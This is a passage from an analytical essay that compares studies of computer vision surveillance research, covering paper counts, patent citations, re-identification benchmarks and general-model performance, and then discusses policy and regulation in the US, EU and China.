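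English-language papers also reveal little about what police forces develop for themselves. *The Public AI Research Portfolio of China's Security Forces* (2021), a CSET study cited in the brief's notes, found 470 computer vision papers published between 2010 and 2019 from China's Ministry of Public Security, which oversees domestic policing. Military branches supported most of the security forces' 50,000 AI publications, and the military's computer vision work seemed to be about remote sensing and target recognition. The vast majority of the publications were in Chinese, so the brief's method would have missed them.

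Acharya and colleagues suggest adding data on patents, private research, camera deployment and government policy. The largest study to link computer vision papers to patents reached conclusions that sound very different from theirs.

### From papers to patents

Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues (2023), in *The Surveillance AI Pipeline*, collected more than 19,000 papers presented between 1990 and 2020 at the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR), the field's most influential conference, and more than 23,000 patents that cite them. Six of the researchers also closely read 100 papers from 2010 onward and 100 patents that cite those papers, and noted what kind of data each technology was meant to extract.

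*Nature* published the study in 2025. In the sample, 90 percent of the papers and 86 percent of the patents extracted data about humans, according to Nature Asia's *コンピュータービジョンの研究が監視技術にどのように活用されているか* (2025), a press release in Japanese and English. The preprint has the full breakdown:

| Most specific kind of data targeted | Papers | Patents |
|---|---|---|
| Human body parts, such as faces | 35% | 27% |
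| Human bodies | 36% | 38% |
| Human spaces, such as homes, offices and streets | 18% | 16% |
| Other personal traces, such as preferences | 1% | 5% |
| Unspecified | 9% | 13% |
| Only non-human data | 1% | 1% |

The brief's figure for surveillance research was 5.5 percent of computer vision papers. This doesn't contradict the result from Kalluri and colleagues, because much of the difference comes from the definitions. One of the sampled papers describes how to divide a scene into objects, using a picture of an office as an example. Kalluri and colleagues count it as extracting data about a human space. Under the brief's definitions, dividing up an image is a general-purpose task, so the paper wouldn't count as surveillance research.

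Kalluri and colleagues also read whole documents, including the figures. They found a paper on classifying objects that never mentions humans in its text but lists "person" among the objects in the small print of a figure. Software that searches only titles and abstracts can't catch this. Kalluri and colleagues argue that such language hides surveillance, because "object" can mean a pedestrian as easily as a chair. That may be unfair to some researchers, for whom "object" is the standard technical term, but a better object detector is usually also better at detecting people.

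The samples also differ. The close reading covered only papers from a single elite conference that had already been cited in patents. Its 90 percent figure therefore can't be applied to the brief's 260,000 papers, many of which no patent will ever cite. Both studies could be right about their own samples, but neither shows that 90 percent of computer vision research is surveillance.

The study's other main result is that the number of papers cited in surveillance patents rose more than fivefold from the 1990s to the 2010s. Most of that increase comes from growth in patent citations overall. The set contains 664 patent-cited papers from the 1990s and 2,327 from the 2010s, a 3.5-fold rise. The rest comes from a rise in the share of those papers cited in surveillance patents, from 50 to 79 percent.

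That share depends on how the researchers identified surveillance patents. For the full collection, they counted any patent that contained at least one word from a list. The list includes obvious words such as "surveillance" and "pedestrian," but also "hand," "office," "ad" and "friend." As described, the search would flag a patent that used the phrase "on the other hand." The team checked ten random patents for each word and dropped unreliable words, such as "store," but ten is a small sample for words this common.

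The list seems to miss patents as well. It flagged just over 11,000 of the 23,000 patents, or about half, whereas the close reading found human data in 86 percent. So the list errs in both directions, and it isn't clear which error is larger.

A paper also appears to qualify if just one of the patents citing it is flagged, so papers cited by more patents are more likely to qualify. If half of all patents were flagged at random, a paper cited by two patents would have a 75 percent chance of qualifying, and a paper cited by three would have an 88 percent chance. The 79 percent figure is therefore weaker evidence about the papers themselves than it seems. A citation doesn't prove that the invention uses the paper's method, and many patents never become products.

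### Why this ranking puts the United States first

The preprint reports that the United States produced more papers cited in surveillance patents than the next several countries combined. China and the United Kingdom ranked second and third by this measure, although China was far ahead in the brief's paper counts.

The patent study covers three decades, most of them before China took the lead in computer vision, while the brief covers only 2015 to 2019. The patent study also measures influence rather than volume, which tends to favor American work. In the cluster of re-identification papers that Clark and colleagues analyzed, the United States had 13 percent of the country affiliations, but American papers drew 24 percent of the citations. Those citations came from other papers, and patents may follow a different pattern, but the higher American share is consistent with that tendency. The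 brief is the better guide to who was publishing most in the late 2010s, and the patent study to whose work inventors have drawn on.

The patent ranking counts papers that surveillance patents cite, so an institution that publishes a lot of influential computer vision research will rank high whatever its interest in surveillance. The top institutions are Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon University, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and the Chinese University of Hong Kong. Trinity College Dublin, where co-author Abeba Birhane works, overstates what the ranking shows when its announcement describes them as "producing the most surveillance." Company names can also mislead readers about where research is done. Clark and colleagues note that Microsoft does much of its re-identification research through its laboratory in Beijing.

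Kalluri and colleagues place more emphasis on how widespread the pattern is. Among institutions with at least ten patent-cited papers, 74 percent had most of those papers cited in surveillance patents. The same was true of 83 percent of countries. The word list probably inflates both numbers, but neither this study nor the brief supports the idea that surveillance research is the specialty of one country.

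### General methods that a count by task misses

The patent study also found surveillance patents citing work on "background subtraction" and "computer graphics," topics with no explicit link to people. Counting papers by surveillance task excludes such work by design. Acharya and colleagues acknowledge this problem and use the most cited re-identification paper of 2019 to illustrate it.

*Bag of Tricks and A Strong Baseline for Deep Person Re-identification* (Luo, Gu and colleagues, 2019) tested how much a simple system could gain from better training. On Market-1501, a set of images of 1,501 people from six cameras, adding six techniques one at a time raised rank-1 accuracy from 87.7 to 94.5 percent. Rank-1 accuracy is the share of searches in which the top result shows the right person.

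The brief takes this as a sign that general-purpose training methods, more than methods made for re-identification, drove progress on the test. The paper only partly supports this. Two of the techniques, starting training gradually and making the network less confident in its predictions, are clearly general, and together they added 1.1 points. Blanking out random rectangles in the training images added 2.6 points. This can help with many vision tasks, but Luo and colleagues describe it as a way to help re-identification systems when something blocks the view of a person.

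Luo and colleagues designed a component called BNNeck, which added another 2.1 points. Re-identification networks are often trained both to sort images by person and to place images of the same person close together. These goals can conflict, so BNNeck gives each its own version of the network's output. Luo and colleagues credit it with the largest gain of the six. It did produce the largest gain on their other test set, from Duke University, but on Market-1501 the random rectangles helped slightly more.

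The baseline system is better evidence for the brief's argument, because most of what it needed came from research that no list of surveillance terms would find. It scored 87.7 percent before any of the six techniques were added, and it was built on ResNet50, a standard image network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled everyday photos.

The paper also shows that a system with a high benchmark score can be much less accurate in a new place. When the team trained the system on Market-1501 and tested it on the Duke cameras, the version with all six techniques found the right person first only 27.5 percent of the time. Without the random rectangles, the figure was 41.4 percent. A police force that bought the system because of its 94.5 percent benchmark score would probably find it much less accurate on its own cameras.

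Two of the lead authors did part of this work as interns at Megvii, a Chinese company known for face recognition. The paper lists only two universities and the Chinese Academy of Sciences as affiliations, so counting papers by affiliation would miss Megvii's involvement.

Since then, general models have become much more capable, and many can answer questions about images without any training for a particular task. Qin, Ou and colleagues (2025), in *Face-Human-Bench*, compared three of them with early specialist systems on tests that cover all six of the brief's tasks. The table gives the best result from the three general models:

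| Test | General model | Early specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion recognition, basic expressions (accuracy) | 77.7% | 74.2% |
| Action recognition (average precision) | 22.3% | 19.8% |
| Person re-identification, pairs of images (accuracy) | 88.7% | 95.3% |
| Face recognition, standard photos (accuracy) | 92.6% | 99.5% |
| Face recognition, partly covered faces (accuracy) | 58.7% | 82.9% |
| Facial spoofing detection (error rate) | 14.8% | 9.4% |
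| Crowd counting (average error) | 1,593 people | 110 people |

The general models did slightly better on emotions and actions, and far worse on crowds and difficult faces. Their crowd estimates were worse than random guesses, which were off by 1,513 people on average. But these were open models from 2024 or earlier, and the field changes quickly, so the results are best read as a minimum for what general models can do now.

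More recent tests of face verification, the task of deciding whether two pictures show the same person, have had mixed results. In *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (2026), Google's Gemini averaged 90.0 percent accuracy, ranging from 80.1 percent for Asian women to 94.5 percent for Black women and white men. Smaller open models do much worse. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) sets each model's threshold so that it accepts strangers at the same rate as it rejects true matches. At that threshold, four general models had error rates between 16 and 34 percent on one benchmark, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

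Results also depend on the difficulty of the test. The 88.7 percent for re-identification in the table comes from comparing two images at a time. Real systems search a large collection and rank every image in it, which is much harder. Balasubramanian (2026), in *Person Re-ID in 2025*, tested 11 models on this kind of search across nine datasets. Models were scored by mean average precision, which is high when all the correct images appear near the top of the list. CLIP, a general model that learned from captioned images, scored below 3 percent on every dataset. A version of CLIP fine-tuned for re-identification was the best model on most of the datasets, scoring 66 percent on the one it was trained on and 51 percent on Market-1501.

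So specialist work still mattered in these tests, but as an addition to a general model. The brief's count includes papers on fine-tuning but not those on the general model itself. As general models improve, research on them will probably account for more of what surveillance systems can do, and a stable share of surveillance papers will be weaker evidence about progress in surveillance.

### What follows for policy

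The brief's numbers don't support Weiss's view that China is unusually committed to surveillance. China's research focus on surveillance was close to the world average, and paper counts don't measure spending. They don't show a commercial advantage either, because companies don't have to publish what they sell.

*Measuring AI Development*, which Clark and colleagues published a month before the brief, gives more concrete advice to policymakers who want to follow surveillance research. It recommends that the US government help fund and organize continuous monitoring of AI research instead of occasional studies. Analysts would update paper counts twice a year and benchmark scores every quarter. Agencies would share the databases, and outside experts would have access to them. One use would be to compare what researchers can do with the face recognition products that a federal standards agency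 already tests, which might give early warning of a big advance.

Pairing paper counts with benchmark scores is sensible because growth in papers doesn't guarantee progress. In re-identification, both rose. The best scores that Clark and colleagues collected on MSMT17, a difficult test, went from 34 percent in 2018 to 69.4 percent by early 2021. But an analyst who followed only Market-1501 would have concluded that the field was standing still, because progress on that test, according to the brief, had already stalled at about 95 percent. Monitors should also track how systems perform in places they weren't trained on, since results on unfamiliar cameras were weak and those conditions are closer to what a police force would experience.

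Acharya and colleagues are more cautious about open publication. They mention concerns that openly published American research may be helping Chinese surveillance, and they quote a 2019 report in which the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warned that research collaborations could make US organizations indirect contributors to human rights violations. They don't propose any restrictions.

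The brief's data give some reasons to doubt that broad restrictions would work. The 525 US-Chinese papers are a much larger share of American surveillance research than of Chinese, so ending these collaborations would affect the United States proportionally more. In re-identification, where China publishes most of the papers, American researchers have relatively little to withhold. Luo and colleagues even posted their code online for anyone to use. A rule limited to the six tasks would also miss general methods, and extending it to cover them would affect most of computer vision.

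Paper counts are not enough to judge whether a particular collaboration is acceptable. That depends on who the partner is and what the partner plans to do with the work, and the brief has no data on either. A university could reasonably refuse to work with a police laboratory in Xinjiang even if the refusal had no effect on what the police can do.

Birhane addresses her proposals to the whole field of computer vision rather than to one country, which fits the evidence that surveillance uses are widespread. She suggests that researchers could refuse to work on surveillance projects, protest against them together, or study the field's ethics instead. These suggestions are demanding, though, for researchers working on methods such as object detection, which has thousands of uses. She also hopes that activists will use the patent findings to demand change.

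Another option is to fund research that protects people from surveillance. The brief notes that there may be easy gains in helping individuals get around face recognition, and it cites Tim Hwang's *Shaping the Terrain of AI Competition* (2020), a CSET report that recommends such work. The paper counts show that facial spoofing detection is a small field, so even a modest grant program could produce a comparable amount of research on evading face recognition. But a technique that hides an activist from a camera may also help a thief fool a login system.

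Laws on visual surveillance mostly govern its use. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned police from using face recognition on live footage of public places, with exceptions such as searching for missing people or preventing a terrorist attack. It also bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. China's rules on face recognition, which took effect in June 2025, allow the cameras in public places only where public security requires them, a condition that gives the police broad discretion. Organizations also can't make face recognition the only way to verify someone's identity if another method would work as well. Both sets of rules exempt research, so laboratories in the EU and China can still develop and publish systems that the local police may not be allowed to use.
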